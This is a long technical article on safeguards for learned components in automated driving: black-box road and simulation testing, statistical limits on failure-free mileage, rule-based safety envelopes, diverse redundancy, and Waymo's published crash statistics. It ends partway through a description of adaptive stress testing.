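# Black-box testing, rule-based envelopes and diverse redundancy as safeguards for machine learning in automated driving

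## The learned component, how it fails and the three safeguards

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a road vehicle within stated limits. Nearly all ADSs now rely on machine learning. Engineers fit a model, usually a neural network, to large amounts of recorded or simulated driving, and the fitted model recognises objects, predicts how they will move or proposes where the vehicle should go. A learned component is a part of the ADS whose behaviour comes from this training.

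A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. Training sets the numbers in that chain, called parameters or weights, and a large network has hundreds of millions or more. Nobody can read these numbers and conclude that the network will recognise every pedestrian. Developers therefore try to limit the harm a wrong output can do by testing the component from outside, enclosing it in explicit rules that can overrule it, and running it beside another system that works differently.

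These safeguards matter more in a driverless car because it has no human driver, who is, at least in theory, the last safeguard in a supervised car. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road throughout and correct any mistake. From Level 3 upward, an ADS performs the whole driving task while it is active. A Level 3 system may still ask a person to take over, but a Level 4 system must reach a safe stop unaided.

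The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developer means it to drive. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, use a small ODD of straight inner-city streets with one lane in each direction, parking lanes alongside, pedestrians and stationary vehicles. Evidence from one ODD may not hold in another. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained small steering networks for two simulated roads. A network trained only on clear-weather images kept its lane in fog on a highway, but its counterpart for an urban arterial with tighter corners left the lane in fog on every lap.

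### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a driverless car is passing a row of parked vehicles on a city street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) divides the car's work, from sensors to wheels, into perception, prediction, planning and actuation (which many engineers call control).

Sensing supplies the raw data. Cameras record colour and brightness, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and relative speed with radio waves. While the van blocks the line of sight, the data contain little or no information about the pedestrian. Perception, which relies mostly on learned components, turns the data into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a speed. In the first frames after the pedestrian appears, the data may show only a shoulder and one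 shoe.

Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The pedestrian may stop at the edge of the van or keep walking. Developers use learned models for this, as well as probabilistic models and hand-written rules. Planning then produces a trajectory, which is the vehicle's proposed path and speed profile over those seconds. In this case, it is probably hard braking within the lane. Learned planners are an alternative to search and optimisation methods. Control converts the trajectory into steering and brake commands, usually with conventional feedback methods.

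A real collision followed much the same course. On 23 January 2026, a child ran from behind a tall SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, into the path of a Waymo robotaxi with no safety driver. *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that the child had minor injuries. Waymo also estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. *Waymo hits child near California elementary school* (The Independent) quoted the company's statement that its technology detected the child as soon as they began to emerge. If that is right, perception worked, and the open question is whether the car's earlier speed was appropriate. *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe* (HotHardware)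 reported that the federal regulator wanted to know whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" for the setting. A car at 17 mph covers about 7.6 metres every second, so much of the outcome depends on the speed the planner sets before a child is visible.

In a modular system, engineers build these stages separately, and the stages exchange data that a person can read, such as a pedestrian's position and speed. Learned components sit mainly in perception and prediction, and sometimes in planning. However, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception module may score well on detection metrics that have little to do with planning, and that each interface can discard information the sensors captured.

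An end-to-end model is one trained model that turns sensor data into a trajectory or control commands, so the learned component covers the whole route from input to output. Some designs learn only part of that route. Cheng and colleagues describe ChauffeurNet, a network that takes a finished list of objects as input and learns only prediction and planning. Early end-to-end models mapped a camera image straight to a steering angle. Guan and colleagues find that many current ones represent lanes, objects or occupied space internally, but train these representations to serve the final plan. A developer may be able to inspect the model's internal estimate of the pedestrian, but that estimate is not an independent check on the trajectory because both come from the same training.

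End-to-end models are also harder to debug. When one fails to brake for the pedestrian, it may be unclear which internal part was responsible. Joint training can produce shortcuts in which the model relies too much on the car's current motion and too little on the images. If the model outputs only a steering or throttle command, the output is difficult to constrain. If it outputs a trajectory, other software can compare that with the road edge and obstacle positions before the car follows it.

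### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

In conventional assurance, a programmer writes code to meet a written requirement, a reviewer reads the code, and testers run every branch. For *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) reviewed the literature and held workshops with Swedish automotive experts. They concluded that source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing, both of which the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 prescribes, do not apply to deep neural networks. The program that runs a network is short and generic, and it executes much the same arithmetic whether the image shows a child or an empty road. A test can therefore run every line and reveal almost nothing about which images the network gets wrong.

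The written requirement is also missing. No one can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values so that the definition covers a person in a wheelchair, a person carrying a ladder and a person half hidden by a van. In practice, as Cheng and colleagues observe, the labelled training data serve as the specification. A finite set of examples is a poor substitute. In *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving*, Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues (2022) list incomplete training data among the points where machine learning does not fit ISO 26262, along with the standard's demand that engineers decompose a design into parts they can examine one by one.

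A slight change in input can also produce a large change in a network's output. Nolte and colleagues attribute this to the same high nonlinearity that lets a network approximate almost any relation between inputs and outputs. Researchers have exploited this sensitivity with adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to mislead a network, and *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) cites demonstrations on several driving perception systems. Better data can repair many weaknesses, but this one may be partly inherent in how networks draw boundaries between classes. A correct answer on one image of the van and the pedestrian therefore gives a tester no guarantee for the next frame.

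Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open world, in which no developer can foresee every situation, and that it would remain if the whole system were hand-written without machine learning. This seems correct for the van. If a programmer forgot that people can stand behind parked vehicles, the car would be as dangerous as one trained on data without such scenes.

### Broken parts and functional insufficiencies

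Automotive standards separate two ways a vehicle can become dangerous. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, which Wäschle and colleagues paraphrase as the lack of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Suppose a connector in the front camera fails just as the pedestrian steps out, and the image freezes. Engineers can list such failures in advance, estimate how often the part fails, and add either a diagnostic that detects a frozen image or a spare camera that takes over.

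ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers the hazards that remain "when nothing has malfunctioned", as Ghalan and colleagues put it. A dangerous limit that exists without any malfunction is called a functional insufficiency. Nolte and colleagues analyse an example that closely matches the scene with the van. Every sensor and processor is in order, but the car follows its lane past the parked vehicles too fast to stop, because it cannot correctly predict the behaviour of pedestrians it cannot see. They trace this to a gap in the specification, which did not state that hidden areas can contain people. A pedestrian in such an area triggers the hazard. They propose adding hidden areas to the system's model of the world and requiring both a competent response to them and training data with labels for them.

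A spare part does not fix a functional insufficiency, and a second copy of the same software has the same gap, as does every other car in the fleet. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported that Waymo's recall followed several incidents in which its vehicles drove past ramp closures into construction sites. These incidents look more like a functional insufficiency than a series of broken parts, though that is an inference from the pattern. The safeguards for learned components mostly address functional insufficiencies.

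### What proofs about neural networks cover so far

Black-box methods would matter less if engineers could use the network's weights to prove that it behaves correctly, which is the aim of white-box verification. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the standard form of the problem. Let f be the function that the network computes, X a set of inputs and ψ a property of the output. The verifier must prove that ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X or find a counterexample. A single test checks the property for only one x.

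The most common property is local robustness. For an image x₀ of class c, the network must assign class c to every image x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, which means every image that differs from x₀ by no more than a small amount ε. A proof of local robustness covers only images close to x₀. If x₀ shows a pedestrian, the proof does not establish how the network classifies other pictures of pedestrians.

Even this is expensive. Exact verification is NP-hard, as the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) notes, so no known method avoids an explosion of computing time in the worst cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call neural network verification an open problem. The winning tool nevertheless settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, by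 proof or by counterexample. That high share has to be read beside the size of the tasks:

- The object-detection task used a cut-down version of the detector YOLOv2 on images of 52 × 52 pixels. The proof had to show that at least one predicted box still found the same object after a bounded disturbance.
- Two vision transformers, a type of network common in current perception, had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classified only about 60% of undisturbed images correctly.
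- The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, came with 18 tasks about changes to pixels, some of them to a single pixel.

Making a network easier to verify can also reduce its accuracy. In one benchmark, researchers trained networks so that a verifier could certify them. When each colour value could shift by up to 8 steps out of 255, the standard-width network classified 57% of test images correctly, and the verifier could certify 35%. A proof about the mathematical network may also not hold in the car, which computes with rounded floating-point numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that the share of problems verifiers solved fell below 10% when they had to check whole networks as actual software.

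The work of Ghalan and colleagues comes closest to driving. They used bound propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through the layers of a network and computes a range that the output cannot leave. For each of many camera positions along a simulated road they took a clear image and a degraded one, and considered every blend

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_degraded − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

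They then bounded how far the steering could drift, averaged along the road, and compared it with the tolerance, the drift that would use up the free space in the lane. For the arterial network that had trained only on clear images, the drift was 0.69 of the tolerance in full-strength fog but 1.01 at s = 0.41. Under low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at s = 0.60. The bound has an advantage over testing at chosen points, because a check of the full-strength conditions alone would have passed a network that left its lane on every lap.

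However, the networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons, and they only steered, at a constant 20 mph, with one camera. The method also needs a mathematical description of the disturbance. Ghalan and colleagues had to leave out rain because the simulator renders it with a random element. They also abandoned a formula for fog that looked realistic but disturbed the network far more than the simulator's own fog did. Nobody has a comparable description of all the ways a person can emerge from behind a van. The lack of a specification, which defeats code review, therefore obstructs proof too, and faster solvers will not supply one. Ghalan and colleagues recommend verification as a complement to simulation.

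### The three safeguards

Black-box testing evaluates a system only by its inputs and outputs, so the method is the same for a modular system and an end-to-end model. Testers can stage the scene with the van on a track, vary it thousands of times in simulation or count events on public roads. The tests measure how often the system fails, which is useful only when compared with an acceptance criterion, a failure rate that someone has set in advance as tolerable. Because the tests are finite, the measured rate applies to the mix of situations tested, which may not include the rare scene that injures someone.

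A safety envelope, also called rule-based encapsulation, is a set of explicit rules that limit what a learned component may make the vehicle do. Borg and colleagues recommended a version of it under the name "safety cage". In the scene with the van, one rule might forbid any trajectory that crosses the space of a detected pedestrian, and another might cap the speed beside parked vehicles so that the car can stop within the distance it can see. Wäschle and colleagues doubt that conventional software can supervise a learned planner, because there are too many ways to plan a trajectory. This objection is weaker when the software is only a checker, which accepts or rejects each proposed trajectory and need not find the best one. A harder problem is that the rules depend on perception. If the car fails to detect the pedestrian, the first rule has no effect, though the speed cap still works because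 it allows for what the car cannot see.

Diverse redundancy means using two or more channels for the same task, each a complete route from sensing to a result, and building them differently so that they fail on different occasions. It addresses what happens when the learned component is wrong. If a camera network misses the pedestrian's shoulder, a lidar channel with a different algorithm may still report an obstacle, and the car can brake or hand over to a fallback that brings it to a stop. Common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several channels at once, reduce this benefit. The van causes such a failure because it blocks both the camera and the lidar, however different their software. Cheng and colleagues count information from other vehicles or roadside equipment as another form of diversity. A sensor across the street could see the pedestrian whom both channels on the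 car had missed.

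## Setting a target failure rate and testing against it by counting

The most direct black-box test of an ADS is to let it drive and count the dangerous events. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020, *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*), so the acceptance criterion must specify a kind of event as well as a rate.

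### Choosing the target

The target can be based on a human crash benchmark, the rate at which human drivers have a given kind of crash. The RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used US figures for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. The crash rate is about 174 times the death rate. A test must run longer to measure the rate of a rarer event, so the choice of severity alone can change the test's length by two orders of magnitude.

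The benchmark also has to measure the same thing as the fleet's records. Waymo gives an example on its public safety data hub from 2022, when US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the rate of crashed vehicles was 3.3 per million miles. A robotaxi operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so if it used the lower figure as its benchmark, an ADS exactly as safe as the average driver would look more than 70% worse.

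The human benchmark also depends on location. In the areas where Waymo drives, it is 6.71 crashes with any reported injury per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The average driver is also a debatable standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. In other research, Waymo has compared its system with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but the company cannot turn that model into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

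A positive risk balance is a broader aim, under which automated driving should do less harm overall than average human driving. Wood, Robbel and colleagues (2019) adopted it in *Safety First for Automated Driving* on behalf of eleven companies, including BMW, Intel and Volkswagen. Gains in one place can offset losses in another, so an ADS that prevented many drunk-driving deaths could have a positive balance even if it hit more children near schools than human drivers do. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to the System Safety mailing list, objects to net crash rates on these grounds and says they fail to capture problems such as negligent driving and the transfer of risk from one group to another.

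The third approach requires the absence of unreasonable risk. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes ISO 21448 as a framework for arguing that functional insufficiencies create no such risk. Waymo makes the absence of unreasonable risk the top-level goal of its safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company divides hazards into groups and sets acceptance criteria before deployment. A fleet with an excellent crash record could fail this test, for instance by driving past stopped school buses. The weakness of this approach is that people must judge which risks are unreasonable, because no statistic can determine that. A developer probably needs a numerical target for total risk and separate criteria for the hazards that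 a total can hide.

### What failure-free hours can establish

Suppose that dangerous outcomes occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that each is independent of the others. The number of outcomes in T hours then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, with mean λT. The probability of seeing none is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT).

If a fleet has driven T hours without a failure, a tester can reject, at 95% confidence, any failure rate λ that would give such a record a probability below 5%. That probability is e^(−λT). Setting it to 0.05 gives λT = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so the upper limit on the rate is about 3.0/T.

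After one failure, the tester asks how likely it was to see one failure or none:

e^(−λT) (1 + λT) = 0.05.

The solution is λT = 4.74, and the upper limit is 4.74/T. The same method works for any number of failures.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that classical confidence limits like these mean only that a worse system would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a good record. They do not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being safe enough, because calculating that probability also requires a starting belief about the system.

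Take an invented target of no more than one dangerous outcome per million hours. With no failures, the test needs 3.0 million hours, or 90 million miles at an average of 30 mph. A hundred cars driving day and night would take about 3.4 years. Each failure makes the test longer:

| Dangerous outcomes seen | Upper limit on the rate | Hours needed | Miles at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/T | 3.0 million | 90 million |
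| 1 | 4.74/T | 4.7 million | 142 million |
| 2 | 6.30/T | 6.3 million | 189 million |
| 3 | 7.75/T | 7.8 million | 233 million |

The target is meaningless until someone defines a dangerous outcome. At 30 mph, it allows 3.3 dangerous outcomes per 100 million miles, which is three times the death rate in RAND's US figures but only about 1/23 of the human injury rate.

The tester also has to set the length of the test in advance. Suppose a developer plans 3.0 million hours, sees one failure and decides to continue to 4.74 million. A system whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage and a further 2.6% chance at the second. Its total chance of passing is 7.6%, so the developer can no longer claim 95% confidence.

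A system that meets the target can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the target, its chance of driving 3.0 million hours without a failure is e^(−1.5), or 22%. At a tenth of the target, the chance is still only 74%. A developer who wants to pass at the first attempt therefore needs a system with a failure rate far below the target.

### RAND's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation in miles. If F is the probability of a failure in any one mile, the probability of getting through the mile safely is R = 1 − F, and the probability of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. A failure-free test gives confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ, so

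n = ln(1 − C) / ln R.

For US road deaths, F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. When F is this small, ln R is almost exactly −F, so at 95% confidence the formula reduces to n = 3.0/F, or 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The distance falls to 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

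Driverless Future, a commentator's blog, objects that Kalra and Paddock counted deaths when they should have counted fatal crashes, and gives 291 million miles instead. The objection is right in principle, because the formula assumes independent events and one crash can kill several people, but the correction is small.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it allows for no deaths during the test, and a test of that length would show only that the ADS is no worse than human drivers. Showing an improvement requires many more miles. If the ADS's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, then over 5 billion miles human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the ADS about 43. Chance typically moves a count of 43 up or down by about √43, or 6.6, so the gap of 11 is just large enough to be significant at 95% confidence. Even then, an ADS with that true rate would pass only about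 half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an 80% chance of passing requires 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the improvement is only 5%.

These longer distances come from a normal approximation to the Poisson distribution. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using it, because it is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism is fair for tests with no deaths or one, where the exact limits of 3.0/T and 4.74/T apply. The inaccuracy has little effect on the 5-billion-mile result, since Kalra and Paddock recommend the approximation only when they expect more than 30 failures. A larger problem is that the death rate for human drivers keeps changing. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and an ADS that matched the 2013 figure might be worse than human drivers by the end of a long test.

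Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety before release through test driving alone, at least in terms of deaths and injuries. They recommended adding other methods, such as simulation and accelerated testing.

### The limits known in 1993 and a Bayesian reply

Two 1993 papers had reached a similar conclusion about safety-critical software. One of them, by Butler and Finelli, considered failure rates such as 10⁻⁹ per hour, which engineers associate with catastrophic failures of aircraft systems. By the 3.0/T rule, testing for that rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli also argued that redundant versions of the software would not shorten the testing, because someone would first have to show that the versions fail independently.

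Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution for the unknown rate (the prior) and updates it with the test results. If the prior is flat, so that no rate is favoured over another, the updated distribution after T failure-free hours is T e^(−λT). The probability of surviving a further T hours is then

∫ T e^(−λT) e^(−λT) dλ = 1/2.

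After three million hours of testing without a failure, there is only an even chance that the next three million will also be free of failures. Much stronger claims need support from something other than the test.

Zhao and colleagues accept the limit and try to use such additional evidence cautiously. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, and with few or no failures the result depends heavily on the prior's shape, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs only two statements from the assessor: a probability θ that the failure rate is already at or below an engineering goal ε, and a floor below which no vehicle's failure rate could go because, for example, tyres sometimes burst. Of all the priors that fit these statements, CBI uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

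With no failures, the worst prior has only two points. It places probability θ exactly at the goal ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above the limit p that the assessor wants to demonstrate. After n failure-free miles, the confidence in the claim is

c = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)],

and solving for n gives

n = [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's target, with the goal that the car be 100 times better than human drivers. An assessor who was 90% confident in advance that the car met the goal would need 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% confident that it met the target. One who was only 10% confident would need 476 million, well above RAND's 275 million. For the invented target of one outcome per million hours, with a goal 100 times stricter, the same two assessors would need about 0.75 million and 5.2 million hours.

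The formula shows how much of the saving comes from the prior. At θ = 0.95 it gives n = 0, so the assessor needs no road test. The saving therefore depends on whether someone can defend 90% confidence that an untested car is already 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means, and on the record of similar systems. That may be reasonable for a subsystem that only brings the car to a stop, but it is much harder to defend if the subsystem relies on learned perception to determine when to stop.

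CBI also requires much more driving after a failure. Supporting a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death takes 3.88 billion miles under CBI with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under the 4.74/T rule. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal ε, because the prior contains no information about lower rates. An assessor also cannot reuse the worst-case prior for a different question. The prior that is worst for confidence in a limit is not the worst for the expected failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that swapping them produces results that are too optimistic.

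### Representative roads and independent trials

All these calculations assume that the test conditions match the conditions of later use. An ADS might have 0.1 dangerous outcomes per million hours in clear weather and 20 in fog. If 1% of the test hours are foggy, the average rate is 0.3 per million hours, and the system has about a 41% chance of completing 3.0 million hours without a failure. If the same system then works in a city where 10% of the hours are foggy, its rate is 2.1 per million hours, about twice the target.

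Assessors can allow for such a change if they know something about its direction. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends CBI to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In the paper's example, 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer scenarios are adverse, and the assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter. In that case, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving added less and less, because it cannot remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is no worse.

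The next assumption is that failures are independent, which is doubtful when a whole fleet runs identical software. The earlier recall of Waymo vehicles that drove into closed construction sites concerned almost 4,000 cars. If a storm or a new type of road closure triggers the same functional insufficiency in many cars, failures come in clusters. In that case, 3.0 million hours without a failure give an upper bound of one per million hours on the rate of clusters, not of individual dangerous outcomes. If each cluster causes five dangerous outcomes on average, the upper bound on outcomes is five per million hours.

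Salako and Muhammad consider a smaller unit, the individual decisions of a monitor that can overrule a planned manoeuvre. They say these decisions are approximately independent at best, because consecutive decisions about the same situation are linked. They also show that an assessor who is trying to be conservative may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion if the log records that the monitor failed but not whether it braked unnecessarily or missed a danger.

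### What a software update does to earlier miles

The calculations also assume that the tested system stays the same. Kaindl and Kramer note that the statistical method in IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, counts earlier use only if the software has not changed at all. By that rule, a developer who retrains a perception network after 2.9 million failure-free hours has to start counting again from zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes a similar position for automated vehicles and concludes that every version needs some road testing of its own.

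Discarding all the earlier evidence seems too strict if the update is small. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked how many miles a new version needs when the assessor has a stated level of confidence that it is no worse than the old one. They used RAND's target and an old version that had completed the 69 million fatality-free miles it needed:

- With certainty that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles.
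- With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million.
- With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million.

The last result looks paradoxical, because the new version needs more than twice the distance that the old one did. This happens because CBI assumes the worst case for the 20% of doubt, in which the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous to accept. A failure-free record for the old version makes this case more credible. Beyond a certain point, more failure-free miles on the old version therefore increase the distance that the new one needs.

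One argument for treating the failure rate as constant despite updates relies on a fixed safety subsystem. If the subsystem catches most of the learned components' errors, it may keep the whole vehicle's failure rate low while those components change. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because retraining changes which errors the subsystem has to catch.

Trends do not solve the problem either. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over. Such models extrapolate from past failures, and the 2020 paper recommends them for planning test programmes but not for safety claims. A falling average is weak evidence about the latest version, which could be worse than the one before.

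### Waymo's 271 million driverless miles

A test fleet of 100 cars could not practically drive the 275 million miles RAND called for. Waymo has now driven almost that far without a human driver, but mostly while carrying passengers. Its evidence therefore came after release, whereas RAND asked what a developer could show beforehand.

Waymo's hub covers 271.3 million miles to the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company did the analysis itself. It takes the crashes from reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator, publishes the data for others to check, and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

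| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo puts the first reduction at 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three crashes where average human drivers would have had 58. With three crashes, the upper limit is 7.75/T, or 0.029 per million miles, about one seventh of the human benchmark. Some serious crashes may be missing, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. But ten crashes would still give a limit of 0.063 per million miles, well below the benchmark. Chance is not a plausible explanation of the difference in serious injuries across the five cities combined.

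Individual cities are less certain. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in three of them, so the 3.0/T rule applies directly:

| City | Driverless miles | Upper limit, per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The result for Los Angeles is clear. Austin passes narrowly, but would not pass with a two-sided 95% interval, which replaces 3.0 with 3.69. The Atlanta data cannot yet show that Waymo is better than the average driver. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quoted Waymo as saying that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over its Atlanta miles up to March, while Waymo had none. A typical driver would have a 30% chance of having none over the same miles.

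Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. With no fatal crashes, the upper limit on its fatal crash rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost the same as RAND's benchmark of 1.09. A single fatal crash would raise the limit to 1.75. RAND's benchmark is also a poor match because it covers all US roads and vehicles, whereas Waymo compares itself with passenger vehicles on city streets. Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them.

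With the same data, whether Waymo meets the invented target of one dangerous outcome per million hours also depends on what counts as a dangerous outcome. At an assumed average of 30 mph, 271.3 million miles is 9.0 million hours. If only crashes with a serious injury count, the upper limit on the rate is 0.86 per million hours and Waymo meets the target. If crashes with any reported injury count, the observed rate is about 20 per million hours and Waymo misses the target, although it has far fewer such crashes than human drivers.

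Some weaknesses of the comparison are hard to measure. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for the parts of each city where it drives, but not for the time of day, and its cities have almost no snow. It corrects the any-injury benchmark for crashes not reported to the police, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts also point out that Waymo drives only on roads it has mapped in advance. These limits are reasons not to apply the result to other places, but they seem too small to explain a twentyfold difference in serious injuries. The crash count also covers the whole vehicle, including the software that checks its planned trajectories, so it does not measure how often the learned models were wrong.

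The total combines many software releases, a practice Waymo defends as normal in vehicle safety research. The changes between releases can be large. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) describes replacing specialised modules with fewer, larger models. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported an 85% reduction in serious injuries after 56 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% after 220 million, which is some evidence that updates have not made the fleet worse on average.

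Crash counts are weak evidence about any single release. Waymo drives just over 4 million miles a week, so a release that stays in use for four weeks covers about 16 million. If it has no serious-injury crashes in that distance, the upper limit on its rate of such crashes is 0.19 per million miles, barely below the human benchmark of 0.21. To reach RAND's 275 million miles without a death, one release would have to stay in use unchanged for about 69 weeks.

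## Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator lets developers test a release before it drives on any road. They can also choose which situations to run, so they can search for dangerous events instead of waiting for them, as they must with a test fleet.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe these searches in a common notation. A disturbance is anything in the environment that the tester can vary, such as the pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a measured distance. Each run has a disturbance at every time step, and x stands for the whole sequence. The simulator f turns x into a record of what happened, f(x), which either satisfies a safety property ψ or violates it. A probability density p(x) describes how likely each sequence is in real traffic. The survey separates three tasks:

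- **Falsification** looks for any x that makes f(x) violate ψ.
- **Most-likely failure analysis** looks for the failing x with the highest p(x).
- **Failure probability estimation** calculates P_fail, the probability that an x drawn from p leads to a failure.

A developer who wants to repair the system can learn from almost any failure, and can use falsification to find failures without knowing p. Checking whether the system meets an acceptance criterion requires the failure probability, P_fail, because the criterion is a rate.

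### Falsification by optimisation

Falsification first turns the safety property ψ into a number that an optimiser can reduce. Suppose ψ requires the car to stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian. The robustness of a run is the smallest value of (distance − 2) during it. A closest approach of 3.5 metres gives a robustness of 1.5, and one of 1.2 metres gives −0.8, which is a failure. The optimiser can use robustness to determine which of two safe runs came closer to failing.

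Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022), in *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, searched for failures of a learned cruise control on a straight highway. Each scenario had four parameters: the initial speeds of the two cars, the gap between them and the speed that the lead car was aiming for. The score was the lowest time to collision during the run, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car driving at 30 m/s, 40 metres behind one driving at 20 m/s, has a time to collision of 4 seconds. One of their search methods was Bayesian optimisation:

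1. Run a few scenarios and record the score of each.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score of untried scenarios, with an uncertainty for each prediction.
3. Run the scenario with the largest expected improvement on the worst score so far.
4. Add the result to the data and repeat from step 2 until a collision occurs or the budget runs out.

Dagdanov and colleagues then retrained the network on the dangerous scenarios, which reduced the number of collisions. Because the network has now trained on those scenarios, passing them is only weak evidence of how it would handle scenarios that the search did not find.

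Searching over four parameters is easy. But if a pedestrian has two components of acceleration at each of 100 time steps, x contains 200 numbers, and trying only two values for each would take about 10⁶⁰ runs. Optimisers avoid trying every combination, but they can get stuck at a sequence that is closer to failure than its neighbours but still safe. The survey therefore favours methods that also explore distant parts of the space. Falsification also doesn't account for how plausible a failure is. It may find one in which the pedestrian leaps out so close to the car that no vehicle could stop, from which the developer learns little.

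### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the likeliest failure. A second program, the adversary, chooses the disturbances one step at a time and receives a higher reward for plausible ones. Engineers first used AST on aircraft collision avoidance. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph:

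1. The adversary sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.
2. The simulator advances one step, and the adversary receives a penalty of log(1 + M), where M measures how far its choice lies from average behaviour. A pedestrian who keeps walking straight, measured without error, costs nothing.
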